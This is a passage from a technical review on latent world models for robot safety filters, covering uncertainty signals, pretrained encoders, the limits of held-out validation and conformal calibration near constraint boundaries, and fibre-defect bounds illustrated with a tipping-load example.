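$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - E(D(\hat z)) \rVert$$

The other two signals depend on how this predictor works. It starts from random noise and refines it in $K$ small steps, each of which gives an estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the finished latent. Flow instability measures how much the estimate still moves in the second half of the steps. Inter-seed variance measures how much the finished latents differ when the predictor starts from $N$ different samples of noise. Hansen and Wang define both in words, which correspond, up to the choice of norm and scale, to

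$$u_f = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)} \rVert, \qquad u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $N$ latents. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so they divide each one by the typical change in the latent per step.

On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the real prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value. The signals also separated divergent rollouts from good ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. However, the amount of motion in the scene alone gave an AUROC of 0.93. The signals outperformed motion more clearly at detecting ignored actions, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80.

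For four tasks, Hansen and Wang also mapped how often the main object visited each position and compared this with the round-trip residual. The residual was highest where data were scarce, especially at the edge of the visited region. In the tall-load log, that edge is at tilts between 0.8 and 1, and the violations are beyond it. The maps are good evidence that the residual rises with distance from the data, but they do not show prediction error.

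The round-trip residual could miss a complete collapse. If the encoder maps a tilt of 1.1 to 0.3, the decoder draws a load tilted at 0.3, the encoder maps that drawing back to 0.3, and $u_r$ is zero. The inter-seed variance would probably be low too, because the log has far more data near 0.3 than near 1. The collapse in the experiments was less complete, and the normalised residual averaged 3.86 on the ten unfamiliar tasks, compared with 1.33 on ten familiar ones. The residual therefore rises in entirely new scenes, but Hansen and Wang did not test it on a familiar scene in which a single safety variable leaves its usual range.

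### What reweighting and new data repaired

Episodes in MMBench2 last between 25 and 1,000 steps, so some tasks dominate the training data. The 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames, while the 20 smallest supply only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang therefore trained the model further while sampling every task equally often. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, by 0.88 decibels (dB) for predicted videos, which is about 18% less squared error, and by 0.44 dB for reconstructions. Extra training alone does not explain the better reconstructions, because training the encoder and decoder further on the original mixture lowered their ratio by 0.01 dB.

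Equal sampling did not improve predictions on the ten unfamiliar tasks. It also would not help with the tall load, because that log has only one task and the 50 near-boundary transitions would remain 0.05% of the data.

For the unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang collected new data, using the round-trip residual to choose what to record. The model predicted the outcomes of many 32-step action sequences. The simulator executed the first 16 steps of the sequence with the highest predicted residual, and then the model planned again. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task this way and compared them with 50 from other sources. The table gives results on the ten unfamiliar tasks. "Prediction" is the gain over repeating the last frame, and the task score, from 0 to 1, comes from planning with the model.

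| New data | Parts trained further | Reconstruction (dB) | Prediction (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Predictor only | 17.21 | −11.29 | not given |
| Random actions | All | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by residual | All | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | All | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | All | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |

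Most of the improvement came from having any data at all from the new tasks. Trajectories chosen by their residual improved prediction by only 0.34 dB over random actions. The difference in task score was larger, but each score is based on three episodes per task.

The row for the predictor alone is the most relevant to safety. When only the predictor was retrained and the encoder and decoder stayed frozen, the new data barely helped, and predictions were still far worse than repeating a frame. Engineers who record the tall load falling and retrain only the predictor may therefore gain little.

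Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a coverage problem. Their results support this for whole tasks missing from the data, but they did not examine coverage near a constraint boundary. None of their measurements separates safe states from violations, and averaging over the whole image could hide an error in the angle of a thin pole. Targeted collection gathers data where the residual is high. If the model represents near-falls as ordinary leans, the residual there may be low, and targeted collection would then tend to miss them. Hansen and Wang themselves leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for data from real robots.

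### Could broad pretraining supply the missing structure?

An encoder trained on millions of varied images has probably seen leaning and fallen objects, so it might give a fallen load its own latent even if the robot's log contains no falls. Hansen and Wang's comparison of encoders supports this. Their own encoder and decoder reconstructed familiar tasks at 38.29 dB but unfamiliar ones at 17.34 dB, roughly a hundred times the squared error. Wan 2.1, a video encoder and decoder trained on much broader data, scored 36.45 dB on familiar tasks and 36.62 dB on unfamiliar ones. The comparison covers only reconstruction, because Hansen and Wang did not train a predictor on Wan's latents.

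Results for control are mixed. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that agents with frozen pretrained encoders mostly handled new colours, shapes and sizes worse than agents whose encoders were trained from scratch. In a pendulum task, the pretrained encoders also mixed the latents of high-reward and low-reward states together, while encoders trained from scratch separated them. The latents of safe and unsafe states could mix in the same way.

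Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) repeated the comparison with larger visual changes in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a driving simulator, they trained agents in clear weather and tested them in fog, rain and darkness. In the worst conditions, the agent trained from scratch lost 87% of its normal performance and the one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 33%. When they changed the table's texture in a robot-arm task, the agent trained from scratch did worse than random actions, and the best pretrained version lost 28%.

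Plots of the latents show why this success may not carry over to safety. The frozen encoders gave the familiar and unfamiliar tables overlapping latents, which is useful because a table's texture does not affect how to pick up an object. But if an encoder gave a leaning load and a fallen load overlapping latents, that would be off-distribution collapse. The encoder trained from scratch put the new table in a separate cluster, so unfamiliar observations do not always collapse onto familiar ones. However, the plots compress the latents to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

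One of the milder tests by Jones and colleagues did move a relevant variable out of its range. They trained the arm on objects inside a square and tested it on new objects in a ring just outside, which widened the square by about 12%. Performance fell by only 4.7% on average, even with the encoder trained from scratch, so encoders can evidently extrapolate a little. They suspect that this shift was easy for convolutional networks, which process an object in the same way wherever it appears in the image. Convolution would not help in the same way with a change in tilt.

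Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, tested pretrained encoders in safety filters. In one task, a simulated car driving between two obstacles spent an average of 8.18 time steps per run in collision without a filter. With frozen encoders, the best pretrained filter reduced this to 4.96, but the other four increased it to between 8.44 and 9.80. An encoder trained together with the world model reduced it to 4.66. Training the encoder further together with the filter (fine-tuning) lowered the best pretrained result to 0.60 and, across three tasks, reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons.

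This is strong evidence that pretrained encoders are a good starting point when the training data includes failures. Here the data contained collisions, and the simulator labelled them or supplied the distance to the nearest obstacle, so fine-tuning could train the encoder to recognise collisions. The tall-load log has no such examples, and Tabbara and colleagues did not test filters on kinds of violation missing from the training data. Fine-tuning also changed the latents, so the existing predictors no longer fitted them. The fine-tuned filters evaluated each proposed action directly, without predicting the next latent. Some became very cautious. In a second driving task, the encoder that had done best with the first car completed 44% of runs before fine-tuning and 26% after, compared with 100% without a filter.

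Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on a log of only safe behaviour could remove useful distinctions. When Jones and colleagues fine-tuned whole encoders on their control tasks, the encoders became much worse at recognising ordinary photographs, and the agents failed on the new table texture. Updating only the last quarter of the layers preserved more of the benefit. Engineers who have no recorded failures may therefore do better to change the encoder as little as possible.

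Even with a perfect encoder, the predictor would still learn only from the robot's own log. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) studies a world model that predicts in the latent space of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. In one simulated maze, after 17 imagined steps, the model placed the agent in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. The steps leading there did not look unusual, and a simple density estimate on the latents separated good predictions from bad ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.65. For the tall load, pretraining might give tilts of 0.95 and 1.1 different latents, but the predictor would still have no recorded fall to learn from.

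## Why does held-out accuracy not certify the latent near the boundary?

Engineers usually judge a trained model on held-out data, which are recorded transitions they set aside before training. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on new transitions of the same kind. The tall-load log contains few near-boundary states and no falls, so a good score on a held-out part of it is weak evidence about the model's accuracy near the boundary and no evidence about its accuracy on falls.

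### Two encoders with the same score

Take any encoder $E$, however good, and build a second one, $E'$, that differs from it only on images of a fallen load. To each of these, $E'$ gives the latent that $E$ gives to an upright load in the same place:

$$E'(o) = \begin{cases} E(o) & \text{if the tilt is smaller than 1} \\ E(u(o)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u(o)$ is the same scene with the load upright, so $E'$ cannot distinguish a fallen load from an upright one, though $E$ may. The log contains no image of a fallen load, so the two encoders produce identical latents for all of it. Every training loss and held-out score computed on the log is therefore the same for both, including the accuracy of any classifier trained on the latents. Adding more transitions of the same kind, however many, would not change this.

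The argument shows only that no score computed on the log can rule out $E'$. It does not imply that training will produce $E'$, which would be an odd function for a neural network to learn. Tests that use other data can still find the problem, for example by photographing a fallen load and feeding the picture to the encoder.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with two natural encoders. The observations are points in a square, and the label depends on whether the second coordinate is positive. In the training data the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one predicts the label perfectly. In deployment they always have the same sign, so an encoder that kept only the second coordinate still gives the right label every time, while one that kept only the first is always wrong. The robot's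 log would have the same flaw if the load leaned only in corners, because position would then predict the lean.

The same argument works if the world changes instead of the encoder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that two problems can match on all the training data but differ in a region with no data, so no learner that has only those data can guarantee low error on both. For example, a load that topples at a tilt of 1 and one with a wider base that topples at 1.2 could produce identical logs.

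Certificates have the same limit. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that if the data look the same in a good case and a bad one, any procedure issues the same certificate in both. Their procedure can refuse to certify, and it did so when they calibrated it on one question-answering dataset and applied it to another.

### A bound that becomes infinite

When the states in use differ from those in the log, but the log covers them all, held-out error still gives a guarantee. Let $p$ be the distribution of states in the log, $q$ the distribution in use, and $\ell(s)$ the error at state $s$, between 0 and 1. Then

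$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,\ell(s)\right] \leq \left(\max_s \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\right)\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]$$

The error in use is at most the error on the log times the largest ratio of a state's density in use to its density in the log. Suppose a new planner takes corners faster, so that near-boundary states rise from 0.05% to 5% of all steps, with the same mix of tilts among them. The ratio is then 100 for near-boundary states and slightly below 1 for the rest, so if the error on the log is 0.03%, the error in use is guaranteed only to be at most 3%.

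If the new planner ever lets the load fall, $q$ is positive where $p$ is zero, so the ratio $q/p$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much existing work assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly, and offers a method for unbounded ratios. The method helps where the data thin out gradually, but not where there are none. Reinforcement learning has a version of the same ratio, the concentrability coefficient, which compares the states the best policy visits with those in the data. Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when this coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement from the data alone is impossible without further assumptions.

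Johansson and colleagues keep the bound finite by weighting the observed errors by the ratio where the log is dense enough and assuming the worst possible error elsewhere. If 1% of the states in use are outside the log's range, this assumption adds one percentage point to the bound. The total may look acceptable, but if that 1% consists of all the falls, the bound would hold even if the filter missed every one.

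Computing the ratio on latents instead of images avoids estimating image densities, which is very hard, but a collapsed encoder makes the ratio look better. For example, the encoder that levels off at 0.3 gives a fallen load a latent that also occurs in the log, so the ratio is finite. Johansson and colleagues therefore add a term, which they mark as unobservable, for the information the encoder discards. In this example, a latent of 0.3 always means a safe load in the log but sometimes means a fallen one in use. The term is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the latent determines the whole observation.

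### How many samples would be enough?

The log does contain near-boundary states, but a held-out set may include too few to test the latent there. A set of 10,000 transitions contains about five with tilts between 0.8 and 1. If the encoder maps all five to upright loads and the classifier gets every one wrong, accuracy can still be 99.95%.

A perfect score helps less than one might expect. If the true error rate is $r$ and the samples are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in $n$ samples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

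$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 samples, the limit on the error rate averaged over all states is about 0.03%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, get from an average to a subgroup by using the fact that the overall error is at least the subgroup's share of the data times the error within it. Near-boundary states make up 0.05% of the data, so their error rate can be as high as 0.03/0.05, or 60%.

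Engineers can do slightly better by looking at the five near-boundary samples separately, since five correct answers rule out error rates above 45%. A useful limit needs far more of them:

| Near-boundary samples, all correct | Upper limit on their error rate | Ordinary transitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 600,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000,000 |

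Engineers would need to hold out six times as many transitions as the whole log contains to bring the limit down to 1%. If the model made a single error on the near-boundary samples, they would need about 950,000 transitions. No number of ordinary transitions would be enough for falls, because the log contains no falls.

The limit also applies to the average error rate over tilts from 0.8 to 1, and most of the samples probably lie near 0.8. Suppose only five of the log's 50 near-boundary transitions have tilts above 0.9, where the arm can no longer save the load. Limiting the error rate there to 1% would take 6 million ordinary transitions.

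These figures assume independent samples, but transitions from one trajectory are not independent. The five near-boundary transitions in the held-out set may be consecutive frames of a single wobble. If so, they count as little more than one sample, and one correct answer rules out only error rates above 95%. If near-boundary transitions always came in runs of five nearly identical frames, the 600,000 would become 3 million. Randomly assigning individual transitions to the training and test sets makes the problem worse, because frames from the same wobble end up in both. Splitting the log by whole trajectories avoids this.

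### When the predicate never changes

Some tests measure how much information the latent carries about a safety label $Y$. The mutual information between the label and the latent $Z$ is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the latent is known. In the log of the tall load, "the load has fallen" is always false. Both entropies are zero, so the mutual information is zero for every encoder, good or bad. Dividing by $H(Y)$ to get a share gives zero over zero. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the latents, is no better, because it can again score 100% by always answering "safe".

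Accuracy can overstate how much the latent encodes about the constraint, even when the data contain violations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm had to hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without overheating it. A probe on latents from ordinary camera images was 87% accurate, although the latents supplied only an estimated 22% of the information needed to determine the label. With an infrared camera, accuracy rose to 97% and the information estimate to 80%. The filter that used only the ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

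The encoder that levels off at 0.3 would pass perfectly if engineers tested it on a predicate that varies in the log, such as "the tilt is above 0.1".

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration offers a formal guarantee, and for almost any model. It sets a threshold from held-out examples so as to limit the error rate on new examples of the same kind. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure. Engineers train the model on one part of the data and compute a score for each of $n$ examples in another part, with higher scores for worse predictions. They sort the scores, and the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. The score $S_{n+1}$ of a new example then satisfies

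$$\Pr(S_{n+1} \leq \hat q) \geq 1-\alpha$$

For the tall load, the score might be the largest error in predicted tilt during a trajectory. With 99 held-out trajectories and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%. A bad model also satisfies this guarantee, but with a larger threshold.

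The ranking step requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of all 100 scores doesn't depend on their order. Consecutive frames generally violate this condition, so *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses one score per trajectory. Independent trajectories from one unchanging process satisfy the condition, but the paper warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors or different operators can still break it. *CLEAR* (2025) adds that calibration can fail badly when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

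A safety filter can break exchangeability between calibration and deployment data by changing which states the robot visits. This can happen if engineers calibrate while the old planner drives the robot and then switch the filter on. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which updating the safety margins changes the control policies and therefore the future scores.

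Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over trajectories. If near-falls occur in 1% of trajectories, the predictions could exceed the threshold in all of them without violating the guarantee. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25. A filter can likewise meet its overall bound and miss one kind of hazard. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites a warning that coverage may be poor for outlying groups, which are probably the ones of most concern.

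Requiring 95% coverage for each individual input does not work either. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, this guarantee requires prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that does not recur exactly. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for a group they choose in advance, such as near-boundary states, if they have enough examples from that group.

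The choice of calibration examples also determines which errors the guarantee limits. The bimanual failure detector uses only normal trajectories, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. To limit missed failures, Kim and colleagues recorded 50 real spills in a second task, where the arm poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They set the threshold so that the filter should miss about 12% of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, it missed 14%, both with a camera alone and with an added touch sensor. However, the camera-only model was poorer, and its filter matched that miss rate by blocking most safe pours. With an empty bottle, it allowed just 18% of the harmless pours, compared with 60% for the filter that could also use touch.

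With $n$ recorded violations, this method cannot guarantee a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ unless it blocks every action. With 50 recorded spills, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is about 2%, and a 1% guarantee requires at least 99 spills. The log of the tall load has no falls, so only a threshold that blocks every action comes with a guarantee.

The guarantee may also cover a latent rather than the true state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a region around the predicted latent distribution so that it contains, with high probability, the distribution the encoder produces at test time. If the encoder gives a fallen load the same latent as a leaning one, that latent can still lie well inside the region. Calibrating a model's uncertainty on safe data is limited in the same way.

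### Can smoothness justify extrapolation?

Engineers extrapolate all the time, and the indistinguishability argument does not rule this out. The argument relies on an artificial encoder, $E'$, whereas real encoders are mostly smooth, so a load that tips a little further looks a little different. With a strong enough smoothness assumption, data from small tilts can support a guarantee about large ones.

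Let $e(\theta)$ be the error in the tilt that a classifier reads from the latent when the true tilt is $\theta$. Suppose the error is close to zero up to a tilt of $\theta_0$ and grows by at most $K$ per unit of tilt after that. Then

$$e(\theta) \leq K\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The classifier recognises a load resting at 1.1 as fallen only if the encoded tilt is at least 1, so the error must not exceed 0.1. If the data establish accuracy up to 0.3, the remaining distance to 1.1 is 0.8, so $K$ can be at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The encoder that levels off at 0.3 has $K$ = 1, because each extra unit of tilt beyond that point adds one unit of error. Assuming that the encoder has no jumps does not exclude this one, because it is continuous.

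Held-out data cannot confirm that $K$ is small enough. At tilts below 0.3, this encoder's error is always zero, so an estimate of $K$ from those tilts would also be zero. The near-boundary samples could expose the problem if engineers examined them separately. They would extend the range of established accuracy to perhaps 0.8, where $K$ could be as large as a third, but engineers would still have to assume how fast the error grows beyond the last recorded tilt. Limiting the network's weights can keep its output from changing too quickly, but the output of an encoder that levels off already changes too slowly.

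Johansson and colleagues treat smoothness in the same way. One version of their bound replaces the worst possible error outside the data with an assumption about how the error can vary. This tightens the bound, but the unobservable term for discarded information remains. Weaker assumptions may not be enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which the learner's error in deployment exceeds one half with high probability, even though the labelling rule stays the same and the training and deployment inputs are close by a standard measure.

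Extrapolation often partly works in practice. Johansson and colleagues cite experiments with classifiers trained on plain images of handwritten digits and tested on digits laid over colour photographs, which never occur in the training data. Accuracy exceeded 55%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, but classifiers trained on labelled images of digits over photographs exceeded 95%. Researchers could not have predicted either figure from accuracy on held-out plain digits.

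Known physics is usually a better basis for extrapolation than smoothness. If engineers know that the load pivots on a fixed edge, they can write the equation for its tilt into the predictor and use it to predict tilts above 1 without having recorded a fall. This works only if the equation holds at those tilts and the encoder still estimates the tilt correctly. The load might start to slide off its base at 0.9, for example, and a log of gentle driving would contain no sign of it. Evidence for the equation has to come from mechanics or from tests on the load itself.

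## How can a latent be tested for lost safety information?

A direct test takes true states that differ in safety and checks whether the encoder gives them different latents. All the true states with the same latent $z$ form the fibre of $z$:

$$E^{-1}(z) = \{s : E(s) = z\}$$

Here $E(s)$ is the latent that the encoder outputs when the robot is in state $s$. If the latent of the tall-load robot holds only x and y, each fibre contains every possible tilt at one place on the floor. The encoder that levels off at 0.3 gives each tilt below 0.3 its own latent, so it loses no information about those tilts. But all loads at one place that lean by 0.3 or more to the same side, including fallen ones, lie on a single fibre.

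A latent safety filter is a function $r(z,a)$ of the latent and the proposed action. If two states $s$ and $s'$ lie on the same fibre, meaning the encoder $E$ maps them to the same latent, then $r(E(s),a) = r(E(s'),a)$ for every action $a$. In their paper on the conservatism of latent safety filters, Mootz and colleagues call a fibre contaminated for an action if that action is safe in one of its states and unsafe in another. Every filter is wrong about that action in at least one state on such a fibre, and retraining the classifier or moving the threshold can only change which states it gets wrong.

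Suppose the planner proposes doing nothing for one step. A load at a tilt of 0.5 then moves to 0.667, where the arm can still save it, while a load at 0.85 moves to 1.13 and falls. Both have a latent tilt of 0.3. A filter that applies a full correction whenever the latent tilt is 0.3 would save every load up to a tilt of 0.9. But it would also interrupt the robot when the load is at 0.35 and needs no help, so lost information can show up as needless interventions instead of falls.

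### What the camera never showed

Two states can share a latent because the robot's sensors give the same observation in both, or because the observations differ and the encoder drops the difference. A second encoder can help only when the observations differ, because any encoder must give identical observations the same latent. For example, if the load leans straight towards the only camera, the image may hardly change, and the robot needs another camera.

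Kim and colleagues studied the first case, in which the observation does not reveal whether the constraint is currently broken. They call this an estimation gap. In their wax-melting task, the wax must stay below 72 °C, but an ordinary camera shows only whether it has melted. The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials of this task.

They explain the failure with a simulated vehicle that heats up while it is on a hot plate. In ordinary images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the plate. They trained one world model on these images alone and another with infrared images added, using 4,000 trajectories of random driving. With infrared, the safety policy accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. With ordinary images alone, the policy stopped the vehicle on the plate, where the damage never became visible.

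To detect such gaps, they estimate how much information an observation $X$ gives about the safety label $Y$. They train a linear probe on the encoder's output and use its average cross-entropy, $H(P,Q)$, in the bound

$$I(Y;X) \geq H(Y) - H(P,Q)$$

Dividing the estimated information by the label's entropy, $H(Y)$, gives a share between 0 and 1. Suppose 10% of frames are unsafe and a probe gives every frame a 10% probability of being unsafe. "Safe" is always the more likely answer, so the probe is 90% accurate. But its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, equal to the label's entropy, so the estimated information is zero. This is why the ordinary camera scored only 22% in the wax task although the probe was 87% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe frames, was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

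The measure does not detect a "prediction gap", where the camera shows a failure only after it has happened. In the rice-pouring task, the ordinary camera scored 96% because spilled rice is easy to see. But the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, because the camera could not show whether the opaque bottle was full.

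Kim and colleagues therefore add a second test, which compares the safety a model predicts 16 steps ahead with what actually happened. In the wax task, the camera-only model falsely predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In the rice task, overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.2% for the camera-only model and 98.5% for the model with touch. But in the cases where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often.

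The training remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The encoder receives ordinary images, but the model is trained to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared images. With a filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% of trials when the filter's model was trained on ordinary images alone.

The information measure did not improve, and at 15% it was slightly lower than before. The researchers expected this, since training cannot add information to an image. The safety policy apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, without learning to read the temperature. It still lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, and on average earlier than the filter that could use infrared when deployed. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt the timing of a filter's interventions, but it does not show that they will fail.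 The score is also a lower bound, because a linear probe can miss information that a larger network could use.

### The margin for prediction error

Control engineers would like to prove that a robot stays safe, and such proofs are much easier for a small latent than for the full state. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out when a proof about the latent carries over to the real system. Let $f(s)$ be the state one step after $s$ under the chosen controller, and let $P(z)$ be the latent that the model predicts after $z$ under the same controller. They measure the prediction error by its largest value over a region of states:

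$$\gamma = \sup_s \lVert E(f(s)) - P(E(s)) \rVert$$

The proof uses a barrier function $\varphi$, a score for each latent that is positive only for safe ones. Its predicted value may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. If $\varphi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent, then in the real system

$$\varphi(E(f(s))) \geq (1-\alpha)\,\varphi(E(s)) - L\gamma$$

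If a system's score is at least $-L\gamma/\alpha$, it stays at or above that value, because $(1-\alpha)(-L\gamma/\alpha) - L\gamma$ equals $-L\gamma/\alpha$. Engineers can therefore allow for an imperfect predictor by leaving a margin of $L\gamma/\alpha$ between the certified region and the unsafe region.

In one example, a car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another car, and a disturbance can push it at a speed of up to 1. The continuous-time version of the formula, with $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, gives a margin of 0.5, so Lutkus and colleagues designed the controller for a distance of 5. In simulation, the controller kept the cars at least 4.5 units apart even when the disturbance always pushed them together.

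$\gamma$ is the worst error anywhere in the region, so an average error on held-out data cannot replace it. For a simulated cart and pole, researchers estimated $\gamma$ on a grid of states and noted that this does not rigorously verify stability.

The encoder in the car example keeps the relative position of the two cars, which is all the constraint depends on. When an encoder loses relevant information, a latent counts as safe under the theorem only if no unsafe state maps to it. For example, the tall-load encoder outputs (x, 2y), and its predictor makes no error, so $\gamma$ is zero. But every latent the encoder produces could also come from a fallen load, so no latent counts as safe and the theorem certifies nothing.

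### The margin for the fibre

A latent may still be useful if the states on each fibre differ only a little in safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure this difference. Let $h(s)$ be the true safety of a state, positive if the state is safe, and let $R$ be the set of states that the system can reach. They choose a reference state $s_z$ on each fibre and define the fibre defect as the largest drop in safety from that reference:

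$$D(z) = \sup_{s \in E^{-1}(z) \cap R} \left[h(s_z) - h(s)\right]$$

If the barrier does not overstate the safety of the reference state, so that $\varphi(z) \leq h(s_z)$, the definition gives $h(s) \geq \varphi(E(s)) - D(E(s))$. Combining this with the first margin, and writing $\bar D$ for the largest defect on any fibre, gives

$$h(s) \geq -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right)$$

This lower limit is negative. To guarantee safety, engineers have to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the lowered barrier still satisfies its condition.

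For the encoder that levels off at 0.3, safety $h$ can be defined as 1 minus the size of the tilt, with a load at 0.3 as the reference, which has a safety of 0.7. If the robot never reaches a tilt above 0.6, the defect is 0.3, and a barrier value of 0.7 guarantees a true safety of at least 0.4. If the load can fall and come to rest at 1.1, the defect is 0.8, and the same barrier value guarantees only −0.1, which doesn't rule out a violation.

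Mootz and colleagues prove that no barrier works if the encoder drops a variable that leaves no trace in later latents, grows by itself and can lower the true safety without limit. In their cart-and-pole example, the latent holds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, but the constraint is that the cart stays on its track. They start two runs with the pole in the same position and the cart at different positions and speeds. The latents and commands are identical in both runs, but one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves it at the opposite end after 9 seconds. A monitor that uses only latents and commands cannot distinguish the runs, even with the whole history.

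If the hidden variable decays on its own, the defect stays finite and a barrier can work, though the defect can still be too large. In a second example, the researchers varied how strongly the hidden variable is damped. The latent barrier stayed at 0.5 throughout, but the true worst-case safety fell below zero when the damping was below a certain value.

### Sixty encoders

The researchers trained 60 small encoders on the simulated cart and pole to test whether either margin identifies good encoders in practice. Each encoder reduces four state variables to two numbers. Half of them, the plain encoders, learned to predict the latent dynamics and reproduce an expert controller's commands. The other half had an extra loss for recovering the cart's position, on which the constraint depends. The researchers call a bound useful if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two margins,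 because otherwise the bound certifies no state.

| | Plain | With position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent prediction error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Latent prediction error, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Estimated fibre defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The table's count of useful bounds excludes one plain encoder because its cart left the track. Prediction error did not distinguish the encoders with a useful bound from those without one. It was larger on average for those with a useful bound, though this difference may be due to chance. An engineer who chose the encoder with the lowest prediction error could easily have picked one without a useful bound. The estimated defects of encoders with and without a useful bound, however, did not overlap.

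As expected, training an encoder to keep the cart's position reduces a defect that depends on that position. The more useful finding is that this training did not worsen imitation of the expert, and that prediction error did not reveal the difference. The bound is also a poor guide to how the robots behaved, because 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on its track in every run. The 29 plain encoders among them were safe in these runs without any proof that they would be. In the one exception, the latent barrier was still at 0.26 when the cart reached the edge of the track.

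The number of useful bounds also depends on the choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 encoders trained with the position loss had a useful bound, though the plain encoders had none at any setting. All the defects are estimated from sampled states, which can miss the worst state on a fibre.

### Counting overlap from labelled transitions

Computing a fibre defect requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have. In the paper on conservatism, Mootz and colleagues propose a measure that needs only logged transitions with a safety label. They call a transition a hazard if the fallback controller could not avoid a failure after the action.

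Real latents are continuous, so two logged transitions practically never have exactly the same latent. The researchers therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, it is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \geq 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

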